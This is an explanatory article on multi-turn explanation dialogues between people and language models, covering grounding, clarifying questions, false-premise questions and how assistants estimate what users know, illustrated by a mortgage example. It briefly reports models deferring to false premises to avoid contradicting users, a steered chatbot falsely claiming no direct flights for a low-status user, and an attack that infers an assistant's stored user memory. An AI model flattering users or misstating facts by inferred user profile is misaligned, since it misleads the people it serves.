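# Multi-turn explanation dialogues between people and language models

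## What an explanation dialogue is

An explanation dialogue is a conversation in which one party (the explainer) tries over several turns to help another (the explainee) understand something (the explanandum). Examples include a pharmacist telling a customer how to take a new medicine and a parent teaching a child a card game. Since the early 2020s, the explainer has often been a language model, a computer program trained on very large amounts of text to reply in ordinary language. People mostly use language models as chat assistants, which they can question, interrupt and contradict.

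The explanandum, or the thing being explained, can change. *Investigating Co-Constructive Behavior of Large Language Models in Explanation Dialogues* (Fichtel, Spliethöver and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a starting point that both parties adapt as they talk. The pharmacist's customer may first ask about the dose and turn out to be worried about drinking alcohol with the medicine.

Explainable AI, the branch of computer science that tries to make AI output understandable to people, has mostly studied explanations as finished objects, such as a chart of the factors behind a risk score. Mathur and Desai (2026) argue in *Explanations as Dialogues* that researchers should study the whole exchange, in which someone asks, gets an answer, doesn't understand it and asks again. They support this with composite scenarios and no measurements, but much older work on human conversation suggests the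 same.

### A mortgage conversation in eight turns

For example, a person who wants to borrow 200,000 at a fixed rate of 5% asks a chat assistant whether a 15-year or a 30-year mortgage is cheaper, and which one to take. This question, turn 1, is ambiguous because the 30-year loan has lower monthly payments but the 15-year loan costs less overall. In turn 2, the assistant answers as though "cheaper" meant the total cost. It recommends the 15-year loan, with monthly payments of about 1,582 and total interest of about 84,700, compared with about 1,074 and 186,500 for the 30-year loan. In turn 3, the person writes "I see" without having understood why the interest differs so much. In turn 4, the assistant moves on to fees for early repayment.

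In turn 5 the person objects that twice the years should mean twice the interest, so the second figure should be about 169,400 and 186,500 must be a mistake. In turn 6 the assistant correctly stands by its figure, explaining that interest accrues each month on the remaining debt, which shrinks far more slowly on the longer loan. In turn 7 the person asks how sure the assistant is and why it recommended the 15-year loan. The assistant replies in turn 8 that the figures follow from a formula and hold as long as the rate doesn't change. It says it is less sure of the recommendation because it doesn't know the person's income or savings, and that it chose the 15-year loan because it saves about 101,800 in interest.

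The formula for the monthly payment is L × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n), where L is the loan, r the monthly rate (5% divided by 12) and n the number of payments (180 or 360). Total interest is n times the payment, minus L. The split of the first payment between interest and debt shows where the person's doubling rule goes wrong.

| | 15-year loan | 30-year loan |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payment | 1,582 | 1,074 |
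| Interest in the first month | 833 | 833 |
| Debt repaid in the first month | 748 | 240 |
| Debt remaining after 15 years | 0 | 135,800 |
| Total interest | 84,700 | 186,500 |

### Explaining a subject and explaining an answer

Most of this conversation explains loans, but the end of turn 8 explains the assistant's recommendation. The statement "I chose it because it saves interest" needs two checks. The first is whether the 15-year loan saves interest, and a calculator can confirm that it does. The second is whether that saving led the model to recommend the loan, which calculating the interest can't show. The model might have favoured the shorter loan because most of the advice in its training text does, or because of something in the person's wording, and then produced a plausible reason when asked.

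A self-explanation is a model's account of why it gave an answer, and it is faithful to the degree that it reflects what actually determined the answer. A self-explanation can be factually accurate and still be unfaithful. Mathur and Desai describe David, a traveller who has told an assistant about a child, a budget and a liking for the outdoors. When he asks why it suggested a destination, the assistant cites those preferences. David is satisfied, but he can't tell whether the preferences shaped the suggestion or whether the assistant assembled them into a reason afterwards. An explanation is more convincing when it fits the earlier conversation well, whether or not it is faithful. In proposals for "agentic interpretability", by contrast, a model uses a conversation of several turns to help people understand the model itself.

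### Explanation as a transfer of understanding

In *A new dialectical theory of explanation*, the philosopher Douglas Walton (2004) describes what any explanation dialogue has to achieve, starting from the difference between explaining and arguing. An argument gives the hearer reasons to accept a statement they doubt, while an explanation helps them understand something they already accept. For example, nobody doubts that cows digest grass, but people may wonder how. By this test, turn 5 of the mortgage conversation calls for an argument, because the person rejects the figure of 186,500. Explaining why the figure is so high won't help until the person agrees that it is.

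*An Explanation-oriented Inquiry Dialogue Game for Expert Collaborative Recommendations* (Shaheen, Budzynska and Sierra, 2025) builds the distinction into a system for discussions among medical experts. Participants can ask for an explanation when they accept a claim but do not see why it is true, a justification when they do not accept it, or a clarification when they do not know a term. In everyday speech, "why?" on its own can be a request for either an explanation or a justification, and the explainer has to work out which.

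Walton considers an explanation successful when it transfers understanding from the explainer to the explainee. The explainer must understand something that the explainee does not, and must also have some grasp of how the explainee sees the matter. The explainee must be able to follow every premise and step. The gap between them has to be fairly narrow, because if they share too little, the explanation needs a lot of background or fails. Walton takes from earlier computer systems a distinction between a trace explanation, which replays the steps by which the system reached its conclusion, and a deep explanation, which builds on what the user already knows. Working through the payment formula line by line would give the mortgage customer a trace explanation, which would be correct but of little use to someone who does not understand that interest accrues on the remaining debt.

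Because "understanding" can seem too vague and private to build a theory on, Walton models it through commitments, the statements a party has openly accepted in the conversation. This makes understanding observable, but a person can accept a statement without understanding it, as in turn 3, where "I see" records an acceptance although the person has not understood. Walton concedes that the feeling of having understood is often misleading. In *A dialogue system specification for explanation*, Walton (2011) later added a test in which the dialogue shifts into an examination to find out whether understanding was transferred. Formal dialogue protocols, which fix the moves each party may make, have since built on this scheme.

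"Transfer" also suggests that information flows only one way. Buschmeier, Buhl and colleagues (2023), in *Forms of Understanding for XAI-Explanations*, prefer the term "co-construction", meaning that explainer and explainee build the explanation together. The mortgage conversation supports this view, since the assistant doesn't find the explanation the person needs until the person objects.

### Common ground

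The standard account of how an explainer knows that a point has been understood comes from psychology. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) define common ground as the knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that two people share and believe they share. Grounding is the process of adding to it. Each contribution has a presentation phase, in which one party offers an utterance, and an acceptance phase, in which the other gives evidence of having understood it. In one recorded example, a man asks a woman whether she and her husband have a car. She answers "have a car?", he confirms, and only then does she say no. She had to understand his question before it counted as asked. Clarifying questions, acknowledgements and corrections are all grounding acts, which are utterances that build or repair common ground.

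People in an explanation dialogue aim for understanding that is "sufficient for current purposes", as Clark and Brennan put it, rather than perfect understanding. Someone curious about mortgages needs to understand less than someone about to sign for one. The two parties may also set different levels. A five-year-old learning a game may be satisfied with their understanding of an instruction long before their father is, so the father keeps testing it.

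A lack of complaint is weak evidence of understanding, and people usually look for positive evidence. Clark and Brennan list three common forms: acknowledgements such as "uh huh", a relevant next turn, and continued attention. An acknowledgement signals only that the listener sees no need for repair. A relevant next turn shows how the listener took the point, so it can reveal a misunderstanding as readily as it can confirm understanding. The "I see" in turn 3 gave the assistant almost no information, while the objection in turn 5 revealed the doubling rule in one sentence.

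Text chat makes all this harder because it removes gaze, nods and puzzled looks, which provide most of the evidence of attention. Clark and Brennan also observed that changing speakers takes more effort when typing than face to face, so people put more into each turn. They argued that partners try to minimise their joint effort, often by offering something provisional and letting the other respond. With a language model the effort is uneven, because a long reply takes the model seconds to write and the person minutes to read.

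A model may not be able to have common ground with anyone. Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley (2026), in *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration*, point out that a model can produce grounding acts simply by repeating the other party's wording, with no shared plan or goal behind them. They therefore use a person and a model's success at a joint task as evidence of common ground. Studies of human pairs face a similar problem, because two people who both happen to know how interest accrues can converse smoothly without either keeping track of the other. *Unconfounding Common Ground* argues that an experiment must therefore hold constant what both partners know and vary only whether they know it in common.

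### What listeners take for granted

Listeners also draw conclusions from what an explainer chooses to include. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, proposed that people in conversation expect each other to cooperate, and sorted the expectation into four groups of maxims:

- Quantity: give as much information as the purpose requires, and no more. Someone mending a car who needs four screws expects a helper to hand over four, rather than two or six.
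- Quality: be truthful, which rules out guesses presented as facts as well as lies.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly, and avoid ambiguity.

Grice had doubts about his rule against saying too much, because extra information might only waste time. But it can also mislead, because hearers assume it has a point. For example, the early-repayment fees in turn 4 could make the person think that fees determine the outcome.

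The maxims can also clash, because a full answer may require more than the speaker has evidence for. For example, a recommendation in turn 2 leads a cooperative listener to infer that the assistant knows enough about the person's finances to give one, which it does not. The question in turn 7 raises this problem directly. Answering it well requires calibration, which means that a speaker's confidence matches how often they are right. About 80% of the statements a well-calibrated speaker makes with 80% confidence are true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paul Grice* describes later attempts to derive Grice's maxims from a more general principle of relevance, but the four headings remain a convenient checklist.

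### Why one explanation does not suit everyone

If the right amount of information depends on what the listener already knows, no fixed text can suit every listener. *Greater Cognitive Effort for Better Learning* cites experiments in which readers who knew little about a topic understood it more deeply with an elaborated text, while readers who knew enough gained more from a leaner one. Psychologists call this the expertise reversal effect. *Rethinking pre-training* gives the usual explanation, that knowledgeable learners already have an organised picture of the subject, so further detail is redundant and distracts them.

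The effect does not always hold. *The Effects of Question Prompts and Worked Examples* describes conflicting results from earlier studies. In mathematical argumentation, worked examples helped the better-informed students most, while in complex problem-solving they helped the less-informed most. Giving beginners more detail is a reasonable first guess, but the explainer should be ready to drop it.

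Telling a model whom to write for has limited effect. In *ELI-Why* (Joshi, He and colleagues, 2025), GPT-4 answered 400 "why" questions for readers with an elementary-school, high-school or graduate education. Raters who did not know the intended audience identified it correctly for about half of GPT-4's explanations, compared with 79% of the explanations that the researchers had picked from the web for 40 questions. GPT-4 is several generations old, and newer models may well do better. Education is also a crude guide to what a reader knows, since someone with a doctorate in physics may know little about mortgages.

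A highly rated explanation may also fail to help people learn. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning* (2025), explanations that language-model judges rated highly gave people no advantage over learning by themselves, while concise expert-written ones helped those who had started out stronger. This comparison relies on exploratory subgroups, so it is better treated as a warning than as an established finding.

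The remaining option is for the explainer to try to find out during the conversation what the explainee has understood, which is called monitoring. In scaffolding, the explainer adjusts the explanation and the amount of help to what they learn from monitoring. After "I see", the assistant could have monitored by asking why the longer loan costs more than twice the interest. If the person had answered with the doubling rule, scaffolding would have meant turning to the first month's payment instead of repeating the totals.

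What counts as understanding depends on the purpose. Buschmeier and colleagues distinguish comprehension (knowing that something is the case) from enabledness (knowing how to do or decide something), and each can be shallow or deep. In the mortgage example, shallow comprehension is knowing that the longer loan costs more in total, and deep comprehension is knowing why. Shallow enabledness would let the person work out the total interest on another offer by following set steps, while deep enabledness would let them choose a loan to fit an uncertain income. Fichtel and colleagues also distinguish the understanding that explainees report from the understanding that a test reveals.

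## Finding out what the person is asking

In the mortgage conversation, the assistant assumed that "cheaper" meant a lower total cost but didn't say so. It could have asked whether the person meant the total or the monthly cost, stated its assumption ("If you mean the total cost, the 15-year loan is cheaper"), or covered both readings ("The 30-year loan is cheaper each month, but the 15-year loan is cheaper overall").

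### Asking, assuming or covering several readings

Some ambiguities don't affect the answer. If someone asks whether "it" stays the same on a fixed-rate loan, they may mean the interest rate or the monthly payment, but the answer is yes for both. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) recommends asking only when the reply would change the result, because every question takes the person time and effort. A prompt in *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) gives the model a similar rule. The model should answer if it can reliably give only one distinct answer, ask if two plausible readings lead to different answers that it can reliably give, and decline if it has no reliable answer under any reading. The decision therefore depends on what information the model has as well as on the wording. If it has information about only one of two towns with the same name, it should answer for that one and say so,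 because asking which town the person means wouldn't help.

People also leave things out. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (Zhang, Bao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes an unclear goal ("help me work on this text") from missing details (a request for a laptop recommendation with no budget). The mortgage question has both problems, because "cheaper" is unclear and the person hasn't mentioned income or savings. The assistant can answer both readings of "cheaper", but it can't cover every possible income, so it has to ask or state its assumption, for example by recommending the 15-year loan if the person can comfortably pay 1,582 a month.

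A stated assumption takes the person almost no effort when it is right, but they have to notice when it is wrong. A question avoids that risk if the person can answer it. Someone who has never thought about monthly and total cost separately may not know how to answer "what do you mean by cheaper?" A prompt in *A Small Model Asks Better* (2026) deals with this by combining two of the moves. When there are two or three plausible options, the model briefly describes each and then asks.

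### Questions that rest on a false premise

Walton's account implies that a "why" question takes for granted that what it asks about is true. Linguists call a claim taken for granted in this way a presupposition, and it can be false. Suppose the person had asked why the bank charges a higher rate in the last 15 years of the 30-year loan. The meaning is clear, so a clarifying question won't help. The rate is fixed, so there is no increase to explain, and the assistant should correct the presupposition first.

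Questions that rest on a false premise are common where people go for explanations. They make up about a quarter of the real questions that *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) draws from ELI5, a Reddit forum for simple explanations. Small open models answered them as fluently as they answered sound questions. Asking the models directly whether a question was sound helped little. Qwen2.5-7B, for example, gave sound questions an average score of 0.93 and false-premise questions 0.84.

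A model may accept a false premise because it lacks the knowledge to reject it or because it tends not to correct people. To separate these causes, Lachenmaier, Sieker and Zarrieß (2025), in *Can LLMs Ground when they (Don't) Know*, asked three models from 2024 about the positions of German political parties. Some questions were direct ("Is it true that the party is in favour of ...?"), and others were loaded, presupposing the opposite of the truth ("Did the voters find out that ...?"). GPT-4o accepted the false premise in 41% of its answers to loaded questions, rejected it in 38% and was imprecise in the rest. The two smaller models rejected it in 21% and 10%. Lack of knowledge explains only part of this, because even where GPT-4o had answered all six direct questions about a position correctly, it rejected the false version in all three attempts only 53% of the time.

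Lachenmaier and colleagues suggest that the models reproduce a human habit of avoiding open contradiction to save the other person's face. GPT-4o also did better on direct questions when the right answer was yes (90%) than when it was no (64%). This fits their explanation, but it fits a simple bias towards "yes" equally well. They did not analyse loaded questions with true premises, so we can't tell from their figures whether a model that rejects more false premises is better at telling true from false or would reject more true premises too.

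Wang, Shwartz and Gonen (2026), in *Don't 'Well, Actually' Me Unless You Know What You're Talking About*, found that methods which catch more false premises tend to do worse on normal questions, because their weak fact-checking also rejects true premises. If three quarters of questions have no false premise, as in the Reddit dataset, a small increase in wrongly rejected premises can cancel out a large gain in corrections.

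Newer models do better in some respects. *FPCO-Dialog* (2026) reports that GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 almost never "corrected" a true premise in dialogues about images. Reasoning before answering also helps, though only partly. *Evaluating Reasoning Models for Queries with Presuppositions* (2026) tested models on false claims, using five wordings that presupposed the claims increasingly strongly. From the weakest wording to the strongest, the accuracy of Qwen 3 8B fell from 75% to 37% without reasoning and from 80% to 55% with it. This is a small model, and the largest ones may lose less accuracy. Still, an explainer has more reason to check a mistake when someone asserts it more confidently in passing.

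### Who does the clarifying in real chats

*Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding* (Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues, 2025) analysed two sets of real conversations between people and OpenAI models, WildChat and Bing Chat, and compared them with MultiWOZ, in which a person plays the assistant. GPT-4o-mini labelled each turn by its grounding act, such as a clarification, a follow-up question or a repair (a direct correction of a misunderstanding). Three of the researchers labelled a sample by hand to check the model's labels. After discussing their early disagreements, they agreed well with one another (a kappa of 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and the model matched their labels reasonably well, with an average F1 score of 0.75 out of 1. Many of the early disagreements were about whether a question was a clarification or a follow-up, so small differences between those two categories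 may be unreliable.

People clarified in 6% of their turns and the models in 2%. People repaired misunderstandings in 18% of their turns when talking with a model, compared with 3% when a human played the assistant. The models gave longer answers than the person had reasonably asked for in 45% of their turns, while human assistants did so in 5%. Shaikh and colleagues class these answers as an inefficient way of dealing with ambiguity. The model covers whatever the person might have meant and leaves them to find the relevant part.

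The 2% figure is weak evidence against the models, because the human assistants in MultiWOZ also asked for clarification in only 2% of turns. Those assistants, though, mostly handled well-defined tasks, such as bookings, and needed to ask less. The high rate of repair is better evidence that the models were missing something.

Misunderstandings also tended to follow one another. In WildChat, the probability that a person's turn dealt with a misunderstanding was 0.12 at the start of a conversation and 0.30 if their previous turn had also dealt with one. In Bing Chat, it rose from 0.08 to 0.32. An early misunderstanding may cause later ones, but a hard task or an unclear writer would produce the same pattern, and the logs don't show which explanation is right.

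Shaikh and colleagues built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening messages from WildChat. They trained a small model to predict from the opening message alone how the person would continue, and kept the messages for which the prediction was confident and correct. The right response on RIFTS is a clarifying question if the person went on to repair or clarify, a follow-up question if they built on the answer, and a plain answer if they did neither. Models from 2024 and early 2025 scored 23% on average, below the 33% expected from guessing. They almost always just answered, so they were right on 96% of the messages that needed only an answer and on about 2% of the others.

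RIFTS scores replies rather strictly. For the message "What causes tailbone pain?", it requires a clarifying question, although a short list of common causes would be a sensible start. Llama 3.1 8B scored 54% when it used a forecaster to decide when to ask. The same method produced the forecaster and selected the test messages, so the gain may be smaller elsewhere.

### Whether 2026 models ask more

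The closest test of 2026 models is VagueBench, by Zhang and colleagues. They took 250 complete requests to a commercial assistant and wrote two vaguer versions of each, one that made the goal unclear and one that also removed details. A request to summarise an article in five bullet points on its economic implications became, in the vaguest version, "Help me work on this article". GPT-5.4 asked a question on 2% of the requests with unclear goals and 11% of the vaguest ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 asked on 9% and 8%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro on 2% and 4%. All three models have since had successors, but like the older models in Shaikh's logs, they usually answered straight away.

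Telling a model to ask more questions does not make it better at judging when to ask. With such a prompt, Qwen3.5-27B asked on 38% of requests with unclear goals, but also on 43% of requests that were already complete. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, also found that prompted models either asked every time or asked questions too vague to recover the missing information. Training works better. After Zhang and colleagues rewarded Qwen3.5-27B for questions that drew out hidden information, it asked on about 90% of the vague requests and 5% of the complete ones.

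It is less clear whether all these questions improved the answers. Zhang and colleagues scored each final answer from 0 to 1 on how well it covered what the person wanted. Training raised the score by 0.29 on the vaguest requests and by 0.15 on those with unclear goals. But it also raised the score by 0.16 on complete requests, which the model mostly answered without asking anything. So the questions seem to have helped mainly where details were missing, and a model can often guess an unclear goal from the details. Unlike real people, the simulated user also answered every relevant question helpfully.

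*ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) covers less helpful users. It expanded 1,020 ambiguous questions into 6,120 short dialogues with six types of simulated user, who might reply precisely, vaguely, off the point, with contradictions or with false information, or refuse to say more. At each turn the model had to choose between asking a clarifying question and answering. The best of ten models, Llama 3.1 70B, chose correctly 77% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the newest, 75%. These models asked far more readily than those tested on VagueBench, probably because this test explicitly gave them the choice.

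Luo and colleagues conclude that models ask too little, especially as a dialogue goes on. GPT-4.1 made the right choice in 78% of first turns and 56% of third turns, where the user's replies had been unhelpful and the right choice was to ask again. Their results also show that models sometimes ask too much. When users refused to say more, Gemini 2.5 Flash answered instead of asking again only 15% of the time, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 did so 36% of the time. After a precise reply that settled the matter, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered only 37% of the time.

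A good explainer therefore also has to know when to stop asking questions. In *One More Turn, Less Regret*, Ta, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) scored whole dialogues by whether the model found the intended meaning, minus penalties for length and useless questions. K2-Think V2 found the meaning in 74% of dialogues but took about four rounds of questions, and its net score was far below zero. Gemini 3.1 Pro found it in 84% and took an average of 1.4 rounds. Success rates alone would make the two models look much closer than they are.

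Models may most need to ask about missing information when they can finish the task without it. *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, on computer tasks whose instructions were partly missing or ambiguous. Unclear goals cut the share of tasks completed by 57 percentage points. Unclear constraints cut it by only 2 points, but compliance with the intended constraints fell by 73 percentage points. Some of those constraints had never been stated, so the models could have learned them only by asking. A mortgage recommendation can fail in the same way, because a model can write one that reads just as smoothly without knowing the person's income.

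Asking is also useless if the model ignores the reply. *Clarification Is Not Correction* (2026) warns that a model may acknowledge a clarification and still answer from the reading it should have dropped. (Models also lose accuracy when details arrive over several turns, which is a separate problem.)

### What being asked does to the person

All of these tests treat a clarifying question as a way of improving the answer. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, studied how asking such questions affects the person who reads the answer. They gave each of 180 people three everyday decisions, such as choosing a smart lock, renting a flat or planning a trip. Half got an answer straight away. The other half first answered two questions about their preferences, then got an answer based on their replies.

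Each decision had three parts, and each part combined a fixed requirement with an open preference. For the smart lock, one part required installation within a week but let the person choose whether to install it themselves or have someone do it. The researchers prepared every paragraph in advance, so they controlled the errors. Of the three answers each participant saw, one met all the requirements and two broke one requirement each. A faulty answer might respect the person's wish to install the lock themselves but recommend one that takes two weeks to arrive. Participants could spot the error by comparing the answer with the requirements, which stayed on the screen.

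| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a correct answer unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Accepted a faulty answer unchanged | 39% | 52% |
| Average time reviewing the answer | 80.7 s | 55.0 s |
| Felt the assistant understood their needs (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.4 |
| Felt a need to double-check (out of 7) | 5.7 | 5.1 |
| Satisfaction (out of 7) | 4.9 | 5.3 |

The questions made people more satisfied and less careful. General trust in the assistant did not differ significantly between the groups, so people seem to have concluded that this particular task was being handled well, rather than that the assistant was reliable.

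The assistant asked about two of the three parts. Participants accepted the answer unchanged 60% of the time when the error was in one of those two parts, and 43% of the time when it was in the third. The group that got no questions accepted it unchanged 39% of the time, so nearly all the extra acceptance concerned the parts the assistant had asked about. Participants also named the error in a change request less often when it was in one of those parts (23% against 37%).

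Zheng and colleagues offer two explanations. People who are asked a question and then see their reply reflected in the answer may feel that part of the task is settled, as they would after successful grounding in human conversation. Or the personalised paragraph may look right because it matches what the person wants. The study can't separate these explanations because everyone who got questions also got a personalised answer, while the computer picked preferences at random for the others. Another experiment could separate them by asking the questions and ignoring the replies, or by personalising the answer from a profile without asking. A better match to what the person wants is also a real benefit, and it probably explains some of the increase in accepted correct answers.

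Another limit of the study is that participants faced no consequences for a bad choice. The main study also used only broken requirements, because in a small pilot six of 21 people spotted a broken requirement but only one spotted a factual error. Nobody knows yet whether questions also make people miss factual errors, which matter more in an explanation.

### When a question is worth its cost

A simple rule is that the assistant should ask a clarifying question when p × L is greater than c. The probability that its best guess at the meaning is wrong is p, the time the person loses if it is wrong is L, and the time they need to read and answer the question is c. Suppose the assistant has a 30% chance of misreading "cheaper", a misreading wastes 4 minutes, and the question takes half a minute. Asking saves 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 minutes on average and takes 0.5 minutes, a net saving of 0.7 minutes.

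Asking a clarifying question can also lose time by making people check the answer less. Suppose 10% of answers contain an error, being asked makes people 13 percentage points more likely to accept a faulty answer, and each accepted error wastes an hour. The extra loss is then 0.10 × 0.13 × 60 = 0.78 minutes per answer on average. This exceeds the 0.70 minutes that asking would otherwise save, so asking loses 0.08 minutes overall.

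Only the 13 points come from Zheng and colleagues, and the other numbers are invented. The result also depends on the error rate. If fewer than about 9% of answers contained an error, asking would be worthwhile again. Participants who got questions also spent about 26 seconds less reviewing each answer and 21 seconds less evaluating it. Counting those 0.77 minutes as a benefit would offset almost all of the loss from reduced checking. Whether they should count depends on what the person would have found in that time. The time saved may well matter more than the missed errors when someone is choosing earbuds, but not when they are choosing a mortgage, because an undetected mistake there could do far more harm than losing an hour.

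By the same arithmetic, it is often better to cover both readings. If the extra sentence about monthly and total cost takes six seconds to read, it avoids an expected loss of 1.2 minutes. Zheng and colleagues did not test such answers, so the effect of such answers on checking is unknown. The advantage also disappears as the number of readings grows, because the answer becomes too long, like many of those in the chat logs.

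### Keeping the question and restoring the checking

The question is still worth asking when the missing detail matters, as income does for the mortgage. Zheng and colleagues propose several ways to keep the question and restore the checking, but they haven't tested any of them.

The assistant can tell the person what the exchange has settled and what it hasn't. After asking what the person meant by "cheaper", it could write, "You said total cost matters most, so I compared total interest. I haven't checked whether 1,582 a month fits your budget." This also shows the person which meaning the model used, so they can notice if it has gone back to the wrong one. Marking the whole topic as "covered" would be harmful because it would strengthen the impression that nothing is left to check.

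The system can also do more of the checking itself. People are least likely to catch errors in the parts of an answer that the system asked them about, so it could compare those parts with the stated requirements again before replying. This requires no effort from the person, but it is only as reliable as the model's checking.

A third possibility is to ask the person to compare specific things, such as the monthly payment and what they have left after rent and bills. Zheng and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which prompts to deliberate reduced overreliance on AI advice, although people liked the prompts less. In the example above, a check that took six seconds and removed half of the extra acceptance would turn the loss of 0.08 minutes into a gain of 0.21 minutes. A vague question such as "does this look right?" would probably help less, because people who have just answered two questions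 are already inclined to say yes.

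## Estimating what the person knows, turn by turn

After identifying the question, the assistant has to judge how much to explain. Researchers use the term "user model" for an assistant's representation of what a person knows, believes and wants. It can be a written list or a pattern inside the network, and it can be wrong without either party noticing.

### Where a user model can reside

The simplest place to keep an estimate of what the person knows is the text of the conversation. A language model draws on the earlier turns each time it replies, so a remark such as "I've never had a loan before" can affect every later answer. The person can read the same text but can't see what the model has inferred from it.

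A model's conclusions about a person may exist only in its activations, the numbers that the network computes as it processes text. The activations might contain an estimate that the person is a teenager even though nobody has mentioned age. People can't see that estimate without special tools.

A product can also keep a written profile, such as "new to mortgages, prefers short answers", and give it to the model with each question. People can check and correct the profile if the product displays it, but its wording may not have the effect they expect. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (2026) examined a recommendation system that uses written profiles. Editing a profile changed the model's internal representation of the user, but the representations grouped people by the wording of their profiles rather than by their tastes. A classifier that used these representations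 to predict people's main genre was right 45% of the time, compared with 53% for always guessing the most common genre.

Finally, an assistant can keep a memory between sessions. Even if the product lists what it has stored, the person may not know which entries shaped a particular answer. Hiding the entries doesn't make them private. *Inferring Hidden User Models from the Behavior of Personalized LLM Agents* (2026) describes an attack in which the attacker sends an assistant requests that leave some choice open, then infers from the assistant's choices what it has stored about the user.

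| Location | What the person can see | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation text | Everything both parties wrote | What the model inferred from it |
| Activations | Nothing, unless someone builds a tool to read them | Anything the tool doesn't look for |
| Written profile | The statements, if the product shows them | How each statement changes the answers |
| Memory between sessions | The stored entries, if the product shows them | Which entries shaped a given answer |

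### Reading estimates from the activations

Researchers usually read activations with a probe, a simple classifier that learns to predict some fact from them. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) built probes to predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status. They had two language models write 13,900 conversations with role-played users, then trained the probes on activations from one of the models, Llama 2 Chat. The best probes were right 94–98% of the time on conversations kept out of the training.

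This accuracy doesn't prove that the model had formed a picture of the user, because the wording of the conversations may be enough to reveal the attribute. In *How High Is 0.6?*, Garg (2026) trained a classifier on short word sequences from the same conversations, without using the network. It was right 92–98% of the time, and the accuracy of every probe that Chen and colleagues used for reading fell within the classifier's margin of error. The role-played users had been designed to reveal the attribute, so Garg concludes that the scores neither establish nor rule out an internal user model.

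Chen and colleagues also have evidence that doesn't depend on these scores. They altered the activations to represent a different kind of user and checked whether the answers changed to match. With the most effective probes, GPT-4 correctly matched the answers to their intended users on 93–100% of the questions. When someone asked about travelling to Hawaii, for example, the chatbot first offered both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set the user's socioeconomic status to low, it claimed there were no direct flights.

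So a representation of the user can change the answers, at least when researchers make large changes to it. This doesn't show how much the model relies on it in ordinary conversations. The four attributes are also a poor guide to whether someone understands how interest accrues, which the mortgage assistant has to estimate.

### Comparing the evidence

A question's wording is the easiest evidence of expertise to get, but a beginner can paste in a question full of jargon and an expert can ask a plain one. In *Clarify User Expertise*, Cao and Huang (2026) asked GPT-4o to judge the expertise behind the same exam-style questions five times. With a simple prompt, agreement between runs was modest (kappa of 0.41 on one set of questions and 0.31 on another). On the second set, the model answered "unknown" 83% of the time, which is reasonable when a question reveals so little.

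The PASSING system asks the person an average of 1.2 questions about the topic before answering. In tests with human participants, it correctly identified their level of knowledge in 56–77% of cases, depending on the model and the question set. An earlier method, which relies on past conversations, was correct in 16–20% of cases, no better than guessing among five levels.

The comparison favors PASSING, though. Participants pretended to have a level of knowledge that the researchers had assigned, using a list of what someone at that level would know. The questions came from existing exams, so their wording couldn't reflect the assigned level. Real users may also describe their knowledge less clearly than someone working from a list.

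How people type may also provide evidence of what they know. In *ExPerT* (Park, Tark and Gong, 2026), 40 participants, mostly university students, researched tasks in chemistry, computer science and business with a chatbot that recorded their keystrokes. For each of 1,270 questions, they rated their own expertise from 1 (novice) to 5 (expert). GPT-4.1 then estimated the rating.

| Method | Average error, in levels |
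|---|---|
| Wording and keystrokes | 0.40 |
| Wording only | 0.49 |
| Keystrokes only | 0.79 |
| Always guessing "novice" | 0.95 |
| Best earlier method tested | 1.16 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that their error is 66% lower than that of the best earlier method. But about half of the questions came from self-rated novices and, judging by the counts at each level, always guessing "novice" would have beaten every earlier method they tested. Their method also had a large advantage because it was given ten other questions from the same person, with that person's ratings. It did worse when the examples came from other people.

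The fairest measure of what keystrokes add is therefore the drop from 0.49 to 0.40. They helped, for example, when an expert asked to be told everything about two scheduling methods. The wording alone suggested a novice, but the expert had typed the technical terms quickly and evenly. Using keystrokes has serious drawbacks for a gain of about a tenth of a level. Slow typing can also come from tiredness, an unfamiliar keyboard or a motor impairment, and recording it raises privacy concerns.

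People can also describe what they know, as they did in this study's self-ratings. This is quick, but someone who has misunderstood a topic may sincerely say they understand it. A direct question such as "Do you know how interest accrues?" has the same weakness. A test question takes more effort, but the answer depends on what the person can work out rather than how confident they feel.

### Updating the estimate

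Bayes' rule shows how much a piece of evidence, such as a test answer, should change the estimate of what a person understands. Let p be the probability, before the new evidence, that the person understands why early mortgage payments are mostly interest. Let a be the probability of the evidence if they understand, and b its probability if they don't. The new estimate is p × a / (p × a + (1 − p) × b).

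Suppose p is 0.4, and the assistant asks the person to explain why the interest part of the payment shrinks over time. Someone who understands answers correctly with probability 0.9, and someone who doesn't with probability 0.2. A correct answer raises p to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.12) = 0.75. If the person only says "Yes, I see", the probabilities might be 0.9 and 0.7, because people often say this without understanding. In that case p rises only to 0.36 / (0.36 + 0.42) = 0.46. These probabilities and the others in the table are illustrative.

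| Evidence | Probability if they understand | Probability if they don't | Estimate, starting from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct answer to the test question | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.75 |
| Wrong answer | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.08 |
| "Yes, I see" | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.46 |
| "Twice the years should mean twice the interest" | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.12 |

About six independent statements of "Yes, I see" would raise the estimate as much as one correct answer. In practice they wouldn't be independent, because someone who says it out of politeness will probably keep saying it. A correct answer is weaker evidence when the question is easy to guess. If the assistant asked only whether the interest part grows or shrinks, half of the people who didn't understand would guess correctly, and a correct answer would raise the estimate only to 0.55.

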